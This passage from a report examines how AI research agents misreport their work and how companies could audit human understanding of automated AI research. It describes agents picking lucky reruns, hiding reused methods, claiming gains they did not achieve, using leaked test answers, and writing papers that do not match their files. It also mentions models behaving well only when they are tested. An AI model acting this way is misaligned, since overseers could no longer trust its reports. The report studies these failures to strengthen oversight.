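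A check is independent only if it relies on something the agent did not write. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that agents' own software keeps, similarly counts evidence as independently witnessed when it rests on material the software did not produce. The scheduler's log would normally meet this standard, but a results file written by the agent would not. A supervisor who recomputed the averages from that file would be checking only the agent's arithmetic.

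The fields about actions are the easiest to check. Under reasoning, a supervisor can verify the result and the costs, but not that the agent chose this idea because of its low cost. Forecasts take the longest to check, because one failed forecast is weak evidence of a problem when the stated chance was 70 percent. If the agent makes forty such forecasts, about 28 should come true. If only 15 do, the supervisor has good reason to discount the next one.

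### InnovationEval and the overstated write-ups

Epoch AI tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project and found that it could not rely on their accounts of the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the evaluation, InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new post-training technique (a way to improve a model after it has learned to predict text) that beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. It had to come up with the ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

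The researchers compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But the method made training much slower, and Sol had inflated its score in ways the task did not allow. When the researchers compared results after similar training times and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the agent claimed one.

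Both agents had rerun nearly identical training jobs and kept the lucky results. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both agents knew that selecting results this way would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

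The agents also described in detail techniques that contributed little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier methods they had built on. Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A supervisor could have confirmed every sentence and still misjudged what the agents had achieved.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original method. GPT-6 Astra used a partial copy of SDPO to get the highest score of any model, but did not mention the method in its account, even though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that had contributed little as its main novelty.

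The report format would have exposed some of this. A count of runs from the scheduler would have shown the repeats, whether or not the agent mentioned them. But no log would have shown that the ideas were old. To find that out, someone had to know the earlier research or read the agent's reasoning. InnovationEval shows that a supervisor has to check for omissions as well as false statements, but it used only one research problem and a handful of models, so it can't show how often agents overstate their results.

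### What reviewers found in the files

A paper can look convincing to a reviewer who never opens the files behind it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ResearchArena, a simple setup in which an agent chooses an idea, runs experiments, and writes and revises a paper. Three agents each attempted 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers.

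An AI reviewer first scored the papers from their text alone, on the ten-point scale used by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 estimated for a typical human submission from the same reviewer's scores. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the study's authors inspected each paper, its files and its reviews.

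| Agent and model | Score from text alone | Change when reviewers saw the files | Paper did not match the files | Paper had false references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from about half a point to less than a tenth. The mismatches included numbers that differed from the recorded results, components missing from the code, and comparisons the agent never ran. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

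The mismatches are stronger evidence than the fall in scores, because anyone can check a mismatch against the files. The two sets of AI reviewers also followed different instructions, so the scores may have fallen only because the second set was stricter. The models date from early 2026, so the rates are probably out of date, but their wide range is still informative, because a supervisor who had learned to trust Codex's reports would have been badly misled by trusting Kimi Code's as much.

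Agents often recognise problems that they do not fix. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested eight models on 100 research tasks each and found that in 660 of the 800 attempts, the agent had recognised a problem and left it uncorrected. Agents overclaimed in 625 attempts, and in 484 the report differed from the record of what the agent had done. In an example from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a human expert criticised a measure as weak and possibly circular. The agents had asked in their final review of their work how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. It is therefore worth requiring agents to list known weaknesses next to the headline result.

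### Agents that corrected themselves

The study of 936 agents provides the best evidence that agents can report honestly. In the first of its 35 laboratories, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours. Agents also checked headline findings by recomputing them from saved output files, and according to Maier, they reproduced every claim they tested. The ledger described earlier made these checks practical because it linked each reported number to a file.

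Only 22.6 percent of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported, whereas InnovationEval's agents presented small gains, or none, as successes. One plausible reason is that the 936 agents earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, while InnovationEval's agents were told to beat a baseline. The two setups also differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause, but a company could test this explanation by varying the goals it gives agents.

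The journal that the agents founded shows how important it is to read the code. When its referees paused because their credit had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that checked answers was looking them up in the answer key. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent.

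Referees who read only the text did much worse. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the text openly described the limitation. An editor could therefore learn almost nothing from the objection about whether a draft was still faulty. A guest editor later turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 that referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion.

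Agents were also poor at judging what their results meant. In 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated it as proof that no effect existed. If an experiment measures a gain of 0.5 points with a margin of error of 2 points, the true effect could range from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.5, so a research lead who read "no effect" might drop a useful method. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

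The agents also had fewer new ideas than people. On continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), 20 percent of their studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, test or problem, compared with 90 percent of papers by people at major conferences. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise reports that the agents did rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

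Two AI judges rated the agents' papers more than two points out of ten higher than comparable human papers for matching claims to evidence, even though the agents' papers often overclaimed. The judges read only the text, and in a separate test, all 21 text-only judging setups that the study checked failed to handle papers with scrambled words properly. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Supervisors should therefore give more weight to the recomputed numbers than to these ratings.

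### Why a second model may repeat the error

A company could ask another model to summarise or review an agent's report, but this helps less than it seems to if the two models are similar. The summariser usually works from the report, so it repeats any mistake that the report doesn't reveal. Even with the raw data, a model with similar training is likely to accept a wrong inference that it would also have made, such as treating a null result as proof of no effect.

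Suppose agents make a serious error in 10 percent of their results, and a reviewer misses a fifth of errors. If the misses are independent, 2 percent of results contain an error that gets through, and a second reviewer cuts this to 0.4 percent. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of the same model as the agents, and half the errors come from a misunderstanding that all the copies share, so no reviewer catches them. One reviewer then lets through 6 percent, and a second reduces this only to 5.2 percent. A supervisor who received three agreeing summaries would feel much safer than the evidence justified.

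Some evidence suggests that models share errors in practice. About two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families had the same blind spots. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) identifies shared systematic errors as a particular risk of agents that people can copy. Language models can also recognise and prefer their own writing, according to earlier research cited in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026).

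A model from another company may make different mistakes, but it is not necessarily a better reviewer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge, which used a different model and software, grade 30 agent-written papers for integrity, and it passed twice as many as the official judge. The researchers also cite research finding that a reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

People miss errors as well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a trial in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. A human reviewer is still useful if they miss different errors than the agent does, especially when they have the files and a specific question.

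### Traceable numbers and raw data

Checking whether a reported number appears somewhere in an agent's files catches few mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misplaced numbers.

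Their own program also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. It certified about a quarter of the claims, and people judged 78 of the 85 certified claims to be traceable. An AI verifier recognised more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers. Most claims the program failed to certify were also sound, so a supervisor should treat a missing certificate as a reason to check the claim, not as a sign of dishonesty.

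*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) takes a stricter approach. An agent must accompany every number it types with a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. Separate software runs this code and compares the result with the number in the text. The data must be unchanged since before the agent started writing, so the agent can't create a file to support its claim.

A further test varied where in the process the check was placed. AI reviewers that read papers with five planted errors quoted the wrong numbers in more than nine out of ten reviews, yet lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100. When the main writing agent could choose whether to use the check, it left as many planted errors as it did with no check. The agent removed every planted error when the check ran automatically after each edit, even when instructed to keep its results favourable.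 A laboratory should therefore run such checks itself instead of relying on agents to run them.

A number can pass a check and still mislead. In one of Nguyen and Bagci's examples, code correctly counts 14 data series, but the sentence is about 12 distinct ones. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests research claims by rerunning the original code, makes the same point about its own checks. A reviewer may also not notice an important omission. Still, running the code can reveal what reading cannot. In one case, it showed that a published paper stated a setting that its released code did not use.

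Sampling the raw data helps supervisors catch mistakes that nobody has written a check for. The agents that plotted error messages as a scientific finding may have calculated every point correctly. If a third of the outputs were error messages, a supervisor who opened ten at random would have had a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one. The supervisor, or software the agent doesn't control, has to choose the sample, because an agent is likely to pick examples that support its account.

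### Which parts of a report deserve trust

AI reports help most with perception. Agents can list far more runs, settings and results than a person could, and other software can check most of the entries. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that when automated verifiers could read the logs, they detected nearly all the execution failures researchers had planted, though they found fewer inconsistencies between papers and code. An unchecked list is much less useful. In InnovationEval, for example, agents left out or played down the reruns that mattered most.

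For comprehension, agents' reports are more useful for identifying problems than for establishing what a result means. In another study described in the survey, agents reviewed 72 student research projects and reliably found technical, code and data problems, but missed problems of interpretation and context. A supervisor can start from an agent's list of weaknesses but should treat its conclusion as a proposal. When a result will change the main system, someone should interpret it without relying on the agent's summary.

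The evidence that reports work is weakest for projection. The studies of agent-written papers tested accounts of finished work, and the operator experiments involved short missions with known answers. A supervisor can use limits on compute and permissions to hold an agent to its stated plan for the next few days, even if the agent's prediction is poor. These limits can't make a forecast of the next model's abilities accurate, so an executive should give an agent's forecast little weight until the company has compared many earlier forecasts with what happened.

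## How much human understanding is enough, and how can it be checked?

As far as Bodkin and colleagues could find, no published scheme for assuring the safety of leading AI models makes development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand it. Several proposals since 2024 have come close. The earliest requires only a person's approval, and later ones require understanding but do not specify how much is enough.

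### From approval to understanding

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), states that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers AI systems building new ones at least as capable as themselves, which is the purpose of much automated AI research.

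The statement doesn't define approval. A supervisor who accepts every proposed training run without reading it has explicitly approved them all, and has arguably assisted by supplying the chips. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They recommend that developers "thoroughly understand" the safety-critical details of how they train their systems, test them and assure their safety, including the training process, the design of safeguards and the experiments that evaluate risk. This means understanding the facts as well as knowing them, which is close to Endsley's distinction between comprehension and perception. They also recommend that developers not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI.

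Companies should meet this recommendation by the time agents automate most of their research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. That is roughly when agents more than double its effective research labour. Cotra's guess of a tenfold increase would put Anthropic far past it, while the lower estimates in METR's staff survey would not. The threshold is not binding. Clymer and colleagues call it a communication tool, and they don't say how a company could show that its staff understand enough.

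*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" that is easier to test. It is the least a person must understand about a task for their oversight to be meaningful. The person must be able to find faults in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and escalate. Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another.

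People don't need to be able to do all the work by hand. A software engineer can forget a language's syntax but has to know what the program assumes and how it could fail. Lin and colleagues would check this by testing the engineer without AI help, for example by planting a bug and asking for a diagnosis. If people fall below the required level of understanding, the organisation should redesign how people work with AI, limit the AI's autonomy, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to a team that can handle it.

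Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight often fails suddenly at the threshold, because AI masks the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. They report no experiment that locates this threshold and give no passing score. Understanding might just as well decline gradually, in which case any minimum would have to be chosen based on how much risk is acceptable.

### Does European law require it?

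Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes understanding a legal requirement, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties cover perception and comprehension, but none expressly requires an overseer to foresee what the system will do next.

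*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who approves every output without checking it provides no meaningful oversight, but that someone who monitors a system and can intervene may oversee it well without taking part in each decision.

It is unclear whether the Act reaches research inside an AI company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, identifies three provisions that matter most:

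- The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company whose European staff use an internal agent could therefore fall under the Act.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, partly by analogy with EU chemicals law. A model trained only to study deception might qualify, but an agent that improves the next commercial model probably would not.
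- Article 2(8) exempts research and testing on a system before anyone puts it into service. This protects early work on a new model, but not necessarily the use of an existing agent to do that work.

Even if the Act applies, Article 14 would cover a research agent only if the agent counted as high-risk, and the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, does not name AI research. Article 14 is therefore more useful as a model for a standard than as a binding rule for supervisors of AI research. Pistillo contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, though that is a different duty from understanding the research.

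### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to independent auditors. Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it the agents did.

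1. Auditors with expert technical knowledge learn the company's systems, then follow its code changes, experiments, use of compute and upcoming approvals.
2. They select some contributions at random and others because they are important, new or show signs of little human review. They prepare without telling the team. They can drop a contribution that looks low-risk, unless it belongs to the random sample.
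3. The team gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. It proposes who will attend, and the auditors can summon anyone else who played a material part.
4. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Contributors can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say if they learned something only afterwards, because the auditors want to establish what they understood when they approved the work.
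5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for closing the gaps, or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect, but it can be a different person each time. A single critical gap is enough for a failure.
6. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, including internal use. Work resumes once the team demonstrates the missing understanding. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws affected releases.
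7. The team or its managers can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team gains nothing by studying in the meantime. Any restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example of a team that built software to try many training settings and pass the best model to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says that the software ignores runs that end early. A colleague then finds in the code that it gives these runs the median score on every measure they did not complete, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the check. People had reviewed every change to the code, so a company that tracked only reviews would have seen nothing wrong.

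### What the audits leave out

Auditors expect three depths of understanding. The table shows this report's own matching of the proposal's topics and depths to the three levels of situation awareness.

| Topic | Depth | What contributors must explain | Level tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Deep understanding | How the parts work together, and why the team chose them | Comprehension |
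| Implementation | Deep understanding | What the code does, including in unusual cases, and how it can fail | Comprehension, with some projection |
| Process | Deep understanding | Why the team changed course and what it gave up | Comprehension |
| Key findings | Familiarity | What the experiments found and how | Perception and comprehension |
| Analysis of results | Familiarity | Which failures and anomalies occurred, and how the team responded | Perception and comprehension |
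| Model internals | Limited | No more than AI researchers in general understand | Hardly any |

The audits barely test perception. Contributors have to know facts about one finished piece of work, but not which agents are running now, what permissions they have or how much activity goes unrecorded. The audits test projection even less. A contributor may be able to say how a program might fail without knowing what the agents will try next or what the next model will be able to do.

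The proposal also concentrates on the researcher's role. Of the fifteen requirements in the earlier table of roles, the audits mainly test whether a researcher knows if an experiment answers its question and, to a lesser extent, which runs the agents started or abandoned. An executive who approves a larger model would be questioned only if they had a material part in a selected contribution.

Requiring only familiarity with results is a weakness, because a result can mislead someone who knows exactly how the experiment worked, as the 97 percent figure from April 2026 could have. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately do not fail people for errors of scientific judgement. In their second invented example, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. She can describe what happened but cannot justify leaving out the first run, and her team passes with advice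 to be more rigorous. This approach separates ignorance from bad judgement and gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it also means a pass does not show that the conclusion is right.

A company could add two short tests to cover the other levels. To test perception, an auditor could ask a supervisor, without warning, which agents are running and what they can access, then compare the answers with the logs. To test projection, supervisors could record forecasts before each large training run, and auditors could score them afterwards.

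### How many audits are enough?

Random selection lets auditors calculate their chance of finding a problem. Let *p* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. One contribution picked at random passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, *n* contributions all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

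With a failure rate of 25 percent, the chance that 17 audits include at least one failure is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99 percent. With a failure rate of 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to reach about the same chance (1 − 0.95⁹⁰).

| Failure rate | Chance of finding a failure in 17 audits | In 90 audits | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | Over 99.9% | 44 |
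| 5% | 58% | 99% | 90 |
| 1% | 16% | 60% | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest two audits a week for a pilot. At that pace, 17 audits would take about two months and 459 would take more than four years. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but they could easily miss a single critical system that nobody understands. To find such a system, auditors have to use their judgement about where to look.

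Whether the independence assumption holds depends on how the auditors choose contributions. Suppose a quarter of a company's teams would fail every audit, the others would pass every one, and all teams produce equally many contributions. Auditing 17 contributions drawn at random from the whole company gives a 99 percent chance of finding a failure. If the auditors save time by picking one team at random and auditing it 17 times, the chance is only 25 percent. If they spread the 17 audits across four randomly chosen teams, it is 68 percent.

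Independence can also fail over time. Once a few teams have been audited, others may learn what the auditors tend to ask. The failure rate may then fall either because people understand more of their work or because they have prepared for the questions.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss 30 percent at random, the 99 percent chances in both worked examples fall to about 96 percent. The drop would be much larger if the auditors all missed the same kinds of failure.

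Even after 17 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Auditors should also count failures instead of stopping at the first one, because the count helps them estimate the failure rate. On average, 17 audits would find about four failures if a quarter of contributions fail and about one if 5 percent do.

### Who could conduct the audits?

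Comprehension audits require outsiders who spend months inside a company. In early 2026, outside reviewers mostly relied on what companies gave them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, companies supplied the raw written reasoning of their internal models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had for its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

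Assessors now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. This access lets them look for evidence themselves rather than rely on what the company selects. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

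METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which drew on staff interviews and internal data, gives an idea of what outsiders can examine.

OpenAI's arrangement covers more organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

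According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company's commitment to outside evaluators includes testing what its staff understand. An assessor might notice in an interview that a researcher cannot explain a result. A comprehension audit would add the power to summon everyone responsible and to delay the release until someone can explain the result. Current standards for evaluators don't provide these powers either. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, requires access to systems, data and documentation, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people who wrote it.

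### Objections to the audits

The meetings would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff's time, excluding initial training and setting up access. At the same rate, 90 audits would take about 4,100 hours of auditors' time and 600 hours of staff time. Preparation would take longer, because everyone the auditors might choose has to prepare. A researcher with fifty contributions who doesn't know which one will come up has to understand all fifty. The scheme is meant to have this effect, but it could greatly slow a company whose staff now look at agents' work only when something seems wrong.

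Contributors might cram before the meeting. Short notice, follow-up questions and checks against records from the time of approval make this harder. But agents can write convincing decision records, so auditors would need to know whether a person wrote or read them. Cramming has some value, since a researcher who learns in three days how a system works can supervise it from then on. It would mainly make the audit a less reliable measure of how carefully people approve work.

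Scapegoating is harder to prevent. Managers who set impossible workloads could blame researchers for not understanding everything their agents did. Bodkin and colleagues want the organisation to bear the consequences, with no discipline, poor performance reviews or retaliation for individuals, but coworkers will still know whose answer delayed the release. Lin and colleagues add a useful rule that if a job makes understanding impossible, responsibility should shift to whoever designed it. An audit report could apply this rule by stating how many agents each person supervised and how much time they had for review.

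Auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues propose a separate review board, rotation of auditors and, ideally, mandatory audits by a firm that the company does not choose. Only the last of these removes the conflict of interest. Few organisations have the expertise to carry out the audits, and until more do, an auditor that loses one leading laboratory as a client may have only a handful left.

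Competition could weaken the audits even if the auditors are honest. A company that pauses after a failure falls behind rivals that continue. According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This suggests many insiders doubt that companies can slow down on their own. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies also compete on safety and that losing track of their own systems would harm them. Those incentives may be enough for a trial without penalties, but a binding gate probably needs a rule that applies to every leading developer.

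### Nobody has tried one yet

No company has piloted a comprehension audit, so its accuracy and effect on safety are unknown. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. Their proposed pilot would carry no penalties and would measure practical matters, such as whether meetings happen on time and whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90 percent of the time.

That target for agreement is too easy to meet. If two auditors each pass 95 percent of topics at random, they will agree about 90.5 percent of the time. A better pilot would report how far agreement exceeds chance.

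If the pilot found no gaps, it would also be unclear whether staff understood their work or the audit had failed, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. A company could test for this by asking a few volunteers to present agents' work that the volunteers have never examined, without telling the auditors which presentations these are. If the auditors pass them, the audit is not measuring understanding.

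### The case for research without human inspection

Some researchers want to remove human inspection altogether. Bodkin and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' agenda for automating AI research end to end, and a startup called Recursive that uses automated review to detect reward hacking. According to Bodkin and colleagues, both groups acknowledge that safety is an open research problem. Open-source projects already run small research loops in which nobody reviews the intermediate work.

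A serious argument for this approach is that people often rely on things they have tested but cannot explain. Doctors used aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. AI researchers are in a similar position, since nobody fully understands what a large model has learned, and even comprehension audits barely cover it. If evidence from tests is acceptable for the model, it may seem inconsistent to demand an explanation of the code that trained it.

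Human inspection is also unreliable. Reviewers missed most of the errors in some trials, whereas automatic recalculation removed every planted error in Nguyen and Bagci's test. A rule that people must understand every method would also exclude methods that work for reasons people cannot follow, including some that might make AI safer. The rule would exclude more methods as agents improve.

The argument for relying on test results without understanding the work is strong where tests measure what matters and mistakes are reversible. If an agent makes a program run faster with identical output, a company loses little by not knowing how. The argument is much weaker for safety evidence. A model, unlike a drug in a trial, may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. AI reviewers may miss the same problems as the agents they check, and the worst failures may appear only after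 release. Someone who understands how a safety test works can notice that it would miss such a failure, even if every result so far has been good.

Both sides lack evidence they need. Supporters of AI review would need to show that it finds planted flaws at least as well as informed people do, including kinds of flaw its designers did not expect. This would have to remain true as models change, and when the reviewer and the agent come from the same model family. Supporters would also need evidence that good test results predict few serious problems in later use.

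Supporters of human understanding have to show that it makes research safer. A company could audit a random sample of contributions and compare the share in which people later find serious defects with the share among the rest. If audits halved that share from 10 to 5 percent, the study would need about 430 contributions in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The proposed pilot of 22 audits is far too small for this. Studies in other fields have linked situation awareness to performance, which is encouraging, but they did not involve people supervising AI research.

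The human oversight principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a middle position, in which people make decisions at set points instead of approving every action, and developers relax the requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. But people need skill to judge whether agents are reliable, and they may lose it as they approve less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current ways of developing and deploying agents help degrade human oversight. A company that relaxes its approval requirements should therefore keep testing its supervisors as well as its agents.

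Until better evidence exists, how much human supervisors need to understand should depend on what an error could damage. Automated tests are enough for a small, reversible experiment. For a change to the main training process, a person should be able to explain what changed, why the evidence supports it and how it could fail. The standard should be highest for safety tests, monitors and permissions, because an error there could hide errors elsewhere.
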